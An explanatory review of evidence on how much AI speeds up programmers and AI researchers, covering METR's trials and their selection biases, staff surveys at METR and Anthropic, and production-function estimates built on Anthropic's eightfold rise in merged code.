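For the returning programmers, the change from the first trial is clearer than either result alone. The published intervals imply that chance would produce a shift this large about one time in 40 if the two trials were independent and AI's effect had stayed the same. But only 10 of the original 16 came back, so the two groups are not quite the same. The calculation also doesn't allow for any bias in the second trial.

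Commentators have misread these figures in both directions. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, objects to claims that METR had found an 18% boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the returning programmers' estimate as "essentially unchanged", although it had changed from 19% more time with AI to 18% less. METR believes, mainly from talking to participants, that AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

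METR's main reason is a selection effect, bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. One of the original participants told METR that he would like to help but "really like[d] using AI". People who expect AI to save them a lot of time lose the most by joining, so the trial probably missed many of those whom AI helped most. During the first trial, one participant had already said he was unlikely to join another because he didn't want to give up AI for half of his tasks.

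When METR surveyed the programmers who did join, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI but 20 without, because he might be randomly assigned to do them by hand.

Random assignment can't fix either problem. It makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable with each other, but it doesn't make them similar to the tasks that nobody submitted. The estimated speedup could be correct for the tasks in the trial and still be far too low for the programmers' work as a whole.

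Unfinished tasks are a more basic problem, because they make even the two groups in the trial less comparable. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If programmers give up on the hardest of these tasks, the average time without AI comes out too short, and the speedup looks too small. The first trial had few unfinished tasks, with seven in the group without AI and six in the group with it.

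The growing number of programmers who refuse to work without AI is an imperfect measure of how useful they find it, because METR also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but some people who refused at $50 might have agreed at $150.

Agents also made it harder to measure time. Suppose an agent works on a bug for an hour, and the programmer spends 50 minutes of that hour on something else. If she reports the full hour, AI looks much slower than it was. To report only the ten minutes she spent on the bug, she has to remember when she switched between tasks, and a programmer who runs several agents may switch many times an hour. Some participants also told METR that the finished work differed, for example in the amount of testing or documentation, so the two groups' times were not always for equivalent work.

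METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds. Refusals, withheld tasks and abandoned tasks probably do lower the estimates, because they all leave out cases where AI helps most. Errors in recording time and differences in quality could bias the estimates in either direction.

### How much the missing tasks could matter

METR notes that selection seemed to affect only a minority of programmers and tasks, which should limit the bias, but a minority of tasks can contain most of the work. In an invented example, a programmer has ten tasks. Six take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and the other four take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it.

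| Tasks in the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speedup in total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6 × 2 + 4 × 20 = 92 | 6 × 1.9 + 4 × 2 = 19.4 | 4.7x |
| Only the six short ones | 6 × 2 = 12 | 6 × 1.9 = 11.4 | 1.05x |

If the programmer holds back the four long tasks, the measured speedup drops from 4.7x to 1.05x. A trial with thousands of programmers like her would produce the same wrong estimate with a very narrow confidence interval, because the long tasks would still be missing from the data.

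METR's regression would give a different figure even if it included all ten tasks. It averages the logarithms of the times, so every task counts equally, whatever its length. Six tasks at 95% of their former time and four at 10% give an average ratio of about 0.39, or a speedup of 2.6x. This is the typical speedup on a single task, whereas 4.7x is how much faster the programmer gets through her whole list. Without the long tasks, both methods give 1.05x.

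The 4.7x might also overstate what AI is worth to her. It does if the four long tasks are Cadillac tasks, meaning that she would never have spent 20 hours on any of them. If she had always done such tasks and now refuses to do them without AI, the 4.7x is a real speedup. METR's survey showed that people withheld tasks, but not which of these two kinds they withheld.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to roughly estimate the bias. AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample. The cut was 12% on tasks where programmers had expected to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. It was 25% for the programmer AI helped most. TFD then supposed that half of the tasks and programmers were missing, and that AI's effect on them was near the top of the range in the data. Including them would raise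 the average saving to about 20%, a 1.25x speedup.

The true figure could exceed 20%, even though TFD chose assumptions that favour a large speedup, because the calculation assumes that the missing tasks resemble some in the data. If a missing task would take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it, the saving is 90%, far outside the range that TFD observed. TFD acknowledges that no adjustment of this sort can truly correct for missing observations.

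### Other ways to study the effect

METR lists six alternatives to its original design. Each eases some of these difficulties and gives something up.

| Alternative | What it helps with | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people accept the rule against AI and follow it | Long projects, and gains that build up slowly |
| Observational data, such as code records and transcripts of work with agents | Nobody has to work without AI | Random assignment, so the baseline must come from another source |
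| Questionnaires | They can cover people and work that no trial reaches | Measured times, because respondents have to guess the baseline |
| Fixed tasks that researchers set | Participants can't hold tasks back | The participants' own work, and often their knowledge of the code |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | There is no need for a human control group | Any direct measure of how much faster people become |
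| Assigning each person to work with AI or without it on all tasks | People can't choose tasks with the coin flip in mind | Statistical precision, and people who refuse to give up AI entirely |

Randomly assigning people, instead of tasks, to work with or without AI makes the estimate less precise because programmers differ so much in speed. In METR's trials, each programmer did some tasks with AI and some without, so a fast programmer shortened the times in both groups. When each person works only one way, a few fast programmers in one group can look like an effect of AI. Cui and colleagues could use this design because they had thousands of participants. With METR's 57 participants, only a very large effect would be detectable.

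More people would also refuse to join such a trial, since they would have to give up AI for all of their work instead of half. Higher pay might persuade some of them, but not those who think they couldn't do the task at all without AI. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI system of that name, covers 769 tasks by 56 members of the project. They used AI in 96.5% of the tasks for which they gave a clear answer, and they rated 33.2% of tasks as infeasible without it. These ratings are opinions, and some of the tasks might have proved possible. But a trial there would have to either leave out such tasks, as METR's programmers did, or record many failures in the group without AI. A failed task has no completion time, so the average completion time would no longer describe all the tasks.

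Long trials are also difficult because the way people use AI keeps changing. In the same project, the median number of actions an agent took per human prompt rose from 11.0 on 7 August to 28.5 on 4 September. A year-long trial would average over many such changes. This is a good reason to prefer short experiments, even though they are poorly suited to projects that take months.

Observational studies avoid refusals, but they need a substitute for the control group. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows the same programmers at one company for 28 months, starting before most of them used AI, so their earlier work serves as the baseline. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) uses Microsoft's records of who used the new agents and how many pull requests they completed. The research organisation Epoch AI has language models estimate how long code would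 have taken to write without AI. It treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because AI also changes what engineers build.

The median speedup reported in METR's 2026 survey was 3x, far higher than any METR has measured in a trial.

Fixed tasks are the most direct answer to the problem of withheld tasks, because researchers choose the tasks and randomly assign participants to do them with or without AI. Researchers could also agree on a common set. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had run trials of this kind, lists shared task libraries among the emerging solutions. If many people had already done a task without AI, a later study could compare its own participants with those earlier times and might need fewer people to give up AI. However, the earlier participants would have to be similar in skill,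 and the comparison would no longer be fully randomised. The bigger drawback is that fixed tasks are less realistic. METR's first trial found a slowdown partly because the programmers were experts in their own projects, and they wouldn't have that expertise on a task that is new to everyone.

### A trial on research tasks

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, June 2026) reports a small trial that comes closer to AI research than METR's did. It measured how long people took to reproduce the results of 20 published papers in machine learning and social science, which means getting each paper's code to run on its data and checking that the published numbers come out. Researchers often have to do this before they can build on someone else's work. Five evaluators did the work, sometimes with an AI agent and sometimes without, assigned at random. With an agent they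 took less than half the time, a statistically significant task speedup of about 2x.

The true speedup on these papers was probably higher than measured, because each session was limited to three hours. One fifth of the sessions without AI reached the limit before the evaluator had finished, while every session with an agent ended in time. Suppose, for example, four sessions without AI take 2 hours each and a fifth session is stopped at 3 hours, for an average of 2.2 hours. If the average with an agent is 1.1 hours, the measured speedup is 2x. But if the fifth session would have taken 8 hours, the true average without AI is 3.2 hours and the true speedup is 2.9x.

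Other features of the trial make the 2x result less informative about research in general. The evaluators also wrote the paper, so they knew what the experiment was testing and had a stake in the result. The work was also unusually well suited to AI. Nadgir and colleagues found that the best agent solved every task in a revised benchmark of the same type without human help, and the next four solved 97.4%. When someone reproduces a paper, the answer is known and the code has already been written. A researcher testing a new idea has neither advantage and may spend most of the week waiting for experiments to run.

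With later models than those in METR's first trial, and code the participants didn't know, the trial found that AI clearly sped up a task that researchers really do. This counts against the impression METR's first trial could leave, that AI slows experts down whenever its effect is measured properly. The trial also showed that people will still work without AI when someone else chooses the tasks and each session lasts at most three hours. It doesn't update METR's estimates for experienced programmers working in their own code, and converting its result into an uplift for researchers would require knowing how much of their time goes into this kind of work.

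No AI company appears to have published a trial in which its own researchers did their normal work with and without AI. The closest trial under way involves academics. Economists at KU Leuven and the London School of Economics registered *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) in January 2026. They plan to give a randomly chosen half of the participants an AI research tool for about two years, which is long enough to see whether it affects finished research as well as the speed of single tasks. But the trial runs until June 2028, by which time the models behind the tool will be far out of date, and academics in the control group may well be using other AI.

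## Asking researchers how much faster they are

Anthropic has polled its staff several times about how much AI speeds up their work, and METR has surveyed a wider group of technical workers. These surveys need no control group because the respondents themselves estimate how fast they would work without AI.

### What a respondent has to imagine

To answer the question "how much faster are you with AI?", a researcher must recall what she did last month and how long it took, decide what she would have worked on without AI, and estimate how long that would have taken. Few people keep good enough records for even the first step. The other steps depend on her memory of working without AI, which may be old. The respondents to METR's 2026 survey had been programming for 12 years on average, and had used AI to program for the last 19 months.

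A short question leaves most of these choices to the respondent, and different choices give different multipliers. METR therefore asked about the value of people's work in three ways, and separately about speed. Suppose a researcher worked 20 days last month, 15 on experiments that would have taken 25 days without AI and five on a dashboard that would have taken 50. The dashboard is worth as much to her team as ten days of her work without AI.

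| What METR asked about | Her answer | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| How long she would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's | 25 + 10 = 35 days, or 1.75 months | 1.75x |
| What share of last month's value she would have delivered without AI | 20/35, or 57% | 1.75x |
| How many copies of her, without AI, her team would need to replace her | 1.75, or more if the copies lose time coordinating | 1.75x or more |
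| How much longer her tasks would have taken without AI | 25 + 50 = 75 days, or 3.75 months | 3.75x |

She could also take the speed question to mean only the tasks she would have done anyway. She would then leave out the dashboard and answer 25/15, or about 1.7x. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys have tended to think of the tasks they do now, which gives the higher figure.

Asking about shares of value has a different problem when AI helps a lot. Most people would struggle to tell whether they would have delivered 20% or 10% of the value without AI, but the first answer implies 5x and the second implies 10x.

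### METR's survey of early 2026

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They reported a median gain in value of between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question, and a median gain in speed of 3x. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher because of Cadillac tasks.

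The 3x speed figure is less reliable than the value figures. METR gave each response penalty points for signs of carelessness, such as work hours that add up to more than 150% of the total, and removed the worst 10 of 359. About a third of respondents showed no such signs. Most of the main results barely change if METR removes more or fewer responses, but the median answer on speed can change more.

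The answers to the three questions about value did not relate to each other as METR had planned. Asking about the time needed for equally valuable work should give roughly the same multiplier as asking about the share of value delivered without AI, but the answers differed noticeably. Asking about copies should give a higher multiplier, since several people have to coordinate, but it didn't clearly do so. People who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to the others, which METR takes as a sign of broad consistency. Still, the wording alone can more than double the reported gain, from 40% (1.4x) to 100% (2x).

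METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent reported 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. METR notes that the 1.3x is close to the speedup that programmers in its first trial believed they were getting in early 2025, when AI was actually slowing them down. The survey therefore probably captured what people of this kind thought in 2025, but the trial is a reason to doubt they were right.

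METR recruited respondents through GitHub, academic directories, X, and its own staff and their professional contacts, so they weren't a random sample. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, though a far higher share of its staff and their contacts did. It paid around 70% of the participants, an average of $200 each. With so few people replying to the emails, even a modest difference between those who answer and those who don't could change the result considerably. People who had strong views about AI, or had already thought a lot about their own productivity, may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

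Reported gains were higher among people who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains in value of any group it examined. They may have been more realistic, because they knew from METR's trial how badly people judge their own speedup. But they may also have overcorrected for that finding, done work that AI helps with less, or had less freedom to move to tasks where it helps more. METR weakly favors the first explanation, but it can't confirm this from the survey because it has no independent measure of how much its staff gained.

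METR also examined the seven people who claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both were overstating their gains. Two others described AI agents doing things that METR doubted the agents could do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in quantity or speed rather than value. The last two had given too little information to judge.

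None of the seven claims held up as stated, but this is weak evidence about the other respondents. METR chose the most extreme answers, which are the most likely to contain mistakes, and a median hardly changes if seven of 349 people exaggerate. Its reviewers also relied on their own impressions, and useful work inside a company may leave no public evidence.

As another check, METR asked how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, which shows that people value the tools highly but is weak evidence of whether a 2x gain is real. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate each person's salary from their employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their estimated wage. Employees also don't receive most of the value they produce, so someone whose work became twice as valuable might sensibly offer much less than half their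 pay.

### Polls of Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's most detailed staff survey is its 2025 study of 132 engineers and researchers. Anthropic reports that they estimated a productivity gain of 50%, or 1.5x, and that both their use of Claude and their productivity gains increased "2-3x" over a year. The "2-3x" figure compares two percentages, so it is not a speedup multiplier. For example, a gain that grew from 20% to 50% would be 2.5 times as large, but the multiplier would have risen only from 1.2x to 1.5x.

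Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, apparently the questionnaire for this study, offers fixed answers such as "I get 40-60% more done in the same time". The highest is "more than 100%", so a researcher who thought her output had quintupled had to choose the same answer as one who thought hers had slightly more than doubled. The questionnaire also asks people to rate how productive they were 12 months earlier. If Anthropic calculated the growth over the year from these answers, the result depends on people's memories rather than on two separate surveys.

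The survey has separate questions about how Claude affects the time spent on each kind of task and the amount produced. Staff reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task but producing considerably more. This is consistent with people doing more work in about the same hours. The answers don't show how much the additional work was worth, and the questionnaire gives lines of code, documents and plots as examples of output.

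For its next models, Anthropic published much smaller polls in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. According to METR, the polls for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. The 16 staff in the Opus 4.6 poll reported a mean gain of 152%, or about 2.5x, and a median of 2x. The highest answer was 700%. If all 16 answered the question and only one gave that answer, that person raised the mean from about 2.15x to about 2.5x.

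The poll for Claude Mythos Preview was larger, with 130 respondents and a median of 4x. In the model's system card, Anthropic instead gives the geometric mean, also about 4x, and says that the answers varied widely. The geometric mean of n answers is the nth root of their product. For two people who answer 2x and 8x, it is √(2 × 8) = 4x, while the ordinary mean is 5x. If both answers are true and the two were equally productive before AI, the pair now produces 5x as much. But if both are noisy guesses at the same underlying gain, and people are as likely to guess double the true value as half of it, 4x is the better estimate. METR considers errors of this kind plausible, though it doesn't think any one average is clearly right.

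Anthropic expects the true uplift in March 2026 was "somewhat lower" than its own figure of 4x, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. It still finds the overall claim plausible and thinks a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research believes reasonably informed employees who have considered the matter in detail would put serial labour acceleration closer to 1.5x, though the poll may have measured something looser.

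Greenblatt also complained that the Mythos system card didn't include the wording of the question or how long people had spent on it. Anthropic has since described the method in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

In the autumn of 2026, The Indian Express reported an average speedup of around 12x for Anthropic's most capable internal model. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures of 2x and 4x, which are medians, because a few very high answers can raise an average far above what a typical person reports. The size of the increase from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview also depends on the statistic used. The median doubled from 2x to 4x, but the geometric mean for Mythos Preview was only about 60% above the ordinary mean for Opus 4.6. The samples also differed greatly in size, and perhaps in who chose to answer.

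### Confusing faster researchers with faster progress

Most of these surveys ask people about their own work. The AI 2027 scenario team tried to ask about progress directly. Starting in late 2024, they asked a few researchers from leading AI companies for the "current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance". Algorithmic progress means better methods for building AI, rather than larger training runs. The baseline was a world without any AI newer than 2022.

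Four researchers gave estimates with a median of 1.15x. One of the forecasters later listed five answers from November 2024 to March 2025, of roughly 1.05–1.1x, 1.15x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 2x. Their median is 1.2x, a gain of 20% rather than 15%. The lowest answer came from someone who had already left a leading company.

The forecaster concluded from answers to other questions that at least two respondents had not understood the difference between faster labour and faster overall progress. Someone who reports their own speedup as the company's will usually give too high a number. Under the rough formula Greenblatt uses, if researchers work 1.2 times as fast but have no additional computing power, algorithmic progress is only about 1.1 times as fast.

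The forecasters' published figure for December 2024 was 1.05x. It was lower partly because their scenario's baseline, the world without AI, included the AI of 2023. They also thought the respondents had not adjusted enough for the difference between labour and progress, and they gave weight to their own views. When a reader asked how they had got from 1.2x to 1.05x, one of the forecasters was not sure of the exact process.

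The adjustment was large, since a speedup of 1.05x would have to compound almost four times to reach 1.2x (1.05^3.7 ≈ 1.2). The forecasters may have been right to distrust a handful of people who had misread the question, but after such a large adjustment the result mostly reflected the forecasters' own judgement. The reader worried that the adjustment could hide a real signal.

### How far to trust the answers

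The main evidence against self-reports is METR's trial of early 2025, in which programmers believed AI had cut their time by 20% when it had increased their time by 19%. They had just finished the tasks and had recorded how long each one took, whereas a survey respondent has to judge a whole month of mixed work, usually without such a record.

The trial shows that people can make large errors in estimating how much AI speeds them up, but its result can't be used to correct later surveys. There is no good reason to expect 130 Anthropic staff to make the same error as 16 open-source programmers did a year earlier, in early 2025. Even if they did, the corrected figure would depend on whether the error is treated as a ratio or a difference, and nothing in the trial favours one over the other. As a ratio, the true time was about 1.5 times what the programmers believed (1.19/0.80), and dividing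 Anthropic's 4x by 1.5 gives about 2.7x. As a difference, the error was 39 percentage points of the time the work would take without AI. A 4x speedup is a 75% cut in time, and subtracting 39 points leaves a 36% cut, or about 1.6x.

Surveys have generally reported larger gains than experiments. METR points out that timing may explain some of this gap, because most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better. METR knows of only one study, its own trial, that collected both survey and experimental data from the same people on the same measure.

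Early enthusiasm is another source of error. People using a new model notice which tasks have become faster before they notice that the remaining tasks now take up most of their time. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic staff made several claims that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller or of a different kind than staff had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic only followed up on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that staff had underrated.

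Incentives probably distort the answers too, though not always upwards. Anthropic's staff were rating their employer's product, and the *Claude at Work Survey* asks for the respondent's name first. An employee who believes in the product, or wants to seem up to date, may report a bigger gain. A company may also benefit commercially from a high number.

Safety rules can create the opposite pressure. The 16-person poll on Opus 4.6 also asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. This question isn't about speedup, but it has similar weaknesses, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises. The questionnaire told staff that Anthropic would use their answers to help decide whether it could rule out ASL-4, a capability level that calls for stronger safeguards.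 It labelled a table as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", which covers both a negligible risk and one of 49%.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question again. It found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that questioning only the people who gave worrying answers could bias the result downwards. For Mythos Preview, one of 18 staff said that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic did not question them further this time, but suspected that their estimates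 would have fallen if it had.

Surveys are cheap and easy to repeat, and a company can run one without taking AI away from anybody. They can cover planning, meetings and long projects that don't fit into a trial, as well as models that outsiders cannot test. Greenblatt argues that collecting the views of employees, managers and leaders is one of the best current ways to estimate uplift inside AI companies, especially from unreleased models.

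Repeated surveys could be useful even if everyone exaggerates. If people always reported twice their true multiplier, a rise from 2x to 4x in the survey would still mean the true multiplier had doubled. But the error would have to stay constant, and it may change as people get used to a tool and read about studies like METR's. The company would also need to ask a similar group the same question each time, which Anthropic's published polls do not do.

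### Better questions and better respondents

METR recommends that AI companies define more carefully what they are asking about, and ask about value instead of speed. Questions about value are harder to answer, though. Respondents disagreed about which version was most intuitive. Many also found the survey tiring, so METR wants to shorten it. A company could perhaps ask fewer questions and have each person explain how they reached their number. The AI 2027 forecaster said he would have adjusted his respondents' answers less if their reasoning had shown they understood how labour differs from progress.

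METR's second main proposal is to ask managers and people who study productivity in the company. A manager already has to judge whether AI tools are worth their cost, and she can look at what several people deliver instead of relying on how fast her own work feels. But she may know little about how her team spends its time, and if she pushed for the tools, she has a motive to think they work.

METR asks for larger samples in Anthropic's surveys, because one or two unusual people can dominate a group of 16. Greenblatt cares less about an unbiased sample and would prefer to hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift in detail. A large sample reduces chance variation but won't help if most people misread the question. A small group of specialists may read it correctly but still share the same opinions about AI. A company could publish results from both groups, and a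 large gap between them would suggest that understanding the definition changes the answer.

Several improvements to these surveys would take little effort. In its review of the Opus 4.6 poll, METR recommends neutral wording, an option for probabilities below 1% or a free choice of percentage, and a statement of how long participants had used the model. Redwood Research wants companies to publish the exact question, how long people spent on it, and what senior staff believe. Ideally, it would like an outside party to run the surveys the same way at every AI company. METR also proposes using one method across companies, which would show whether Anthropic's staff gain more from AI than staff elsewhere or just answered different questions.

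Some people's answers can also be compared with records of their work. METR (2026) estimated time savings of up to 13x from transcripts collected from seven of its staff, and treats such figures as a soft upper bound on true uplift. A self-reported gain well above that bound would need an explanation, but one below it could still be too high because of Cadillac tasks.

METR wants to survey the same people again in later years. It could then compare their forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 with what they report that month. If they report only 1.8x, they expected too much from AI or have become more cautious in judging it. A report of 2.5x would suggest that their estimates are consistent but would not prove the gain, since people can misjudge their productivity the same way twice.

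The most ambitious proposal, from METR, would attach consequences to the question about giving up pay by giving each participant some chance of losing AI access for a month. If the people running the study paid participants the amount they had named, someone who named too little would regret it, and someone who named too much would probably miss out on the money. METR would also ask employers to name an amount, because they receive more of the value. The participants who lost access would work through a month without AI, which other respondents can only imagine. But the design would probably suffer from the same selection effect as METR's second trial.

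## Inferring speedup from the work produced

A company can count what its employees produce instead of relying on their guesses. It compares output per person today with output per person before AI, then infers researcher uplift using a production function, a formula that turns amounts of different kinds of work into total value. Nobody has to give up AI or imagine working without it, but the method needs a historical baseline and assumes that each unit of output is worth as much as it used to be.

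### Anthropic's eightfold increase in code

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Merging means adding finished code to the company's shared codebase. Anthropic divides the number of merged lines by the number of active contributors, meaning everyone who wrote merged code in the previous twelve months.

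Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and as 2024 in another. Using 2024 or 2021–2024 makes little difference, because lines of code per engineer stayed constant over those four years. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, since output began to climb that year. The four flat years are a good reason to accept this historical baseline, because they show no earlier growth that might have continued without AI. Output then rose to 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

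Anthropic describes the 8x increase as that of a "typical engineer", but the figure is based on total code divided by the number of contributors, so a few very prolific people could account for much of it. Anthropic also warns that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

The share of code that AI writes, which was above 80% of merged lines at Anthropic in May 2026, is an even weaker guide to speedup. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert this share into a speedup for engineers. It guesses that even a 90% share would mean a gain of less than 2x, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. One reader objected that engineers at good companies answer for what they merge, so this explanation would require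 a large drop in the quality of merged code. Redwood Research does think counts of merged lines are somewhat informative.

### From eight times the code to 2.83x

In a July 2026 note, Kwa calculates what the 8x implies for researcher uplift. He starts with the Cobb–Douglas function, the simplest standard formula for production with more than one input:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is the value of a researcher's output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He also assumes that AI helps only with code.

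Under this formula, researchers get the most value by spending the same share of their time on coding, however fast it becomes. A researcher with a 40-hour week still codes for 20 hours and produces eight times as much code, while her other 20 hours yield the same as before. Her output is worth 8^½ × 1^½ = √8 ≈ 2.83 times as much. The gain is below 8x because each additional piece of code is worth less when the amount of reading, planning and interpreting stays the same.

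Cobb–Douglas fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at 1, but the real value could be lower or higher. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general formula in which the elasticity, σ, can vary. If g is the factor by which AI raises the code someone writes per hour, M is the increase in total code and U is researcher uplift, then:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

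M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

M is known to be 8, so Kwa can solve for g and U at each elasticity, and then work out how much of their time researchers would now have to spend on coding.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in code per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
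| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Uplift changes little because two effects nearly cancel out. A higher elasticity implies a smaller coding speedup, but the speedup applies to more of the researcher's time. With an elasticity of 0.5, more code is not much use by itself, so she spends most of her time on other work. To produce eight times the code in 17% of her week, she must be coding 23 times as fast, which frees many hours for everything else. With an elasticity of 2, she codes for most of the week, so she needs to be only 4.8 times as fast to produce the same amount of code.

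The cancellation depends on the increase, M, being close to 8x. It is almost exact when M is e², or about 7.39, and weaker elsewhere. If code had really increased 4.4 times, the same formulas would give 2.23x at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.97x at an elasticity of 2.

Kwa also uses the 8x figure to rule out very low elasticities. At an elasticity of zero, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. A researcher who used to spend half her time on other work could at most double that work, even if coding took no time, so she could use only twice as much code, well short of 8x. A reader of Kwa's note on LessWrong pointed out that this limit assumes that no code is wasted. Kwa thinks it reasonable that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time coding, which would put the elasticity at 0.5 or higher.

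### Routine code and high-stakes code

So far the calculation treats all code alike, but AI probably helps most with code where mistakes matter little. Kwa therefore separates low-stakes code from high-stakes code. He assumes the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, and that neither kind easily replaces the other.

If low-stakes code took up half of coding time before AI, an eightfold increase in total lines would require a speedup of 22.6x on low-stakes code and 2.8x on high-stakes code, and researcher uplift would be 2.49x. Across the shares that Kwa considers plausible, from 30% to 90% of coding time, uplift ranges from 2.66x down to 2.33x. These results are more sensitive to assumptions than the simpler ones. At a 30% share, uplift can change by 17% depending on how well one kind of code replaces the other, though it stays above 2x.

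Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, with a central estimate of about 2.5x. He presents this as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no other person did.

Nate Rush of METR agrees that 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, 8x as much code amounts to around 2.5x as much real code. Kwa's basic formula would then give an uplift of √2.5, or about 1.6x.

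### What could bring the estimate below 2x

Wordiness is the easiest of these problems to quantify. Ten programmers in METR's 2025 trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval). Kwa uses a central estimate of 1.83, which he calls "sketchy". Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code, for which his model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x. Under the basic formula, the low end of the confidence interval (1.22) gives an uplift of 2.56x and the high end (2.57) gives 1.76x.

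The programmers in that trial used models from early 2025, which may have been more or less wordy than the ones Anthropic uses. Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the 8x by much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and he has heard that newer models aren't much wordier, so most of the later 3.2-fold increase, from 2.5x to 8x, should be real. Even if all of the earlier increase were padding, the basic formula would still give about 1.8x. But Kwa concedes that when coding becomes very fast, people may stop reading the code, which could bloat it further.

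Output can also be measured by estimating how long the work would take a person without AI, rather than by counting lines of code. In the public repository for OpenAI's Codex, Epoch AI found a small but growing fraction of days on which one contributor produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI. These estimates adjust for some padding, but they can still include work that isn't useful.

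Some additional code is concise but has little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one quick check. These resemble Cadillac tasks. Kwa considers code like this worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. In the basic formula, uplift drops below 2x once the new code is worth less than four times the old. For low-value code alone to push uplift below 2x, it would have to make up about 53% of merged lines if each line were worth 5% of an ordinary one, or about 63% at 20%.

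The calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time in the most valuable way. They may instead code too much because it has become more fun, or because their employer encourages it. Suppose a researcher raises her coding time from 50% to 80% of the week and writes code five times as fast. She produces 5 × 0.8/0.5 = 8 times as much code, but only 0.2/0.5 = 40% as much other work. Her output is then worth √(8 × 0.4) ≈ 1.8 times what it was, by the Cobb–Douglas formula. If she had kept coding for half the week, she would have produced five times as much code and the same amount of other work, and her output would have been worth √5 ≈ 2.2 times what it was.

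The share of time spent coding before AI matters at least as much, and Kwa says he is very uncertain about it. If coding took up a third of the job, eight times the code means an uplift of 2x, since 8^⅓ = 2. The table combines different shares with either the full 8x, Kwa's central correction for wordiness, or Rush's estimate of real code.

| Share of time on coding before AI | 8x the code | 4.4x the code | 2.5x the code |
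|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| 40% | 2.3x | 1.8x | 1.4x |
| 50% | 2.8x | 2.1x | 1.6x |
| 60% | 3.5x | 2.4x | 1.7x |

Kwa's claim that uplift is above 2x therefore holds only if the increase was close to the reported 8x or coding took up about half of the job's time or more. A coding share of 40% and the wordiness seen in METR's trial, neither of which is an extreme assumption, are enough to put uplift below 2x.

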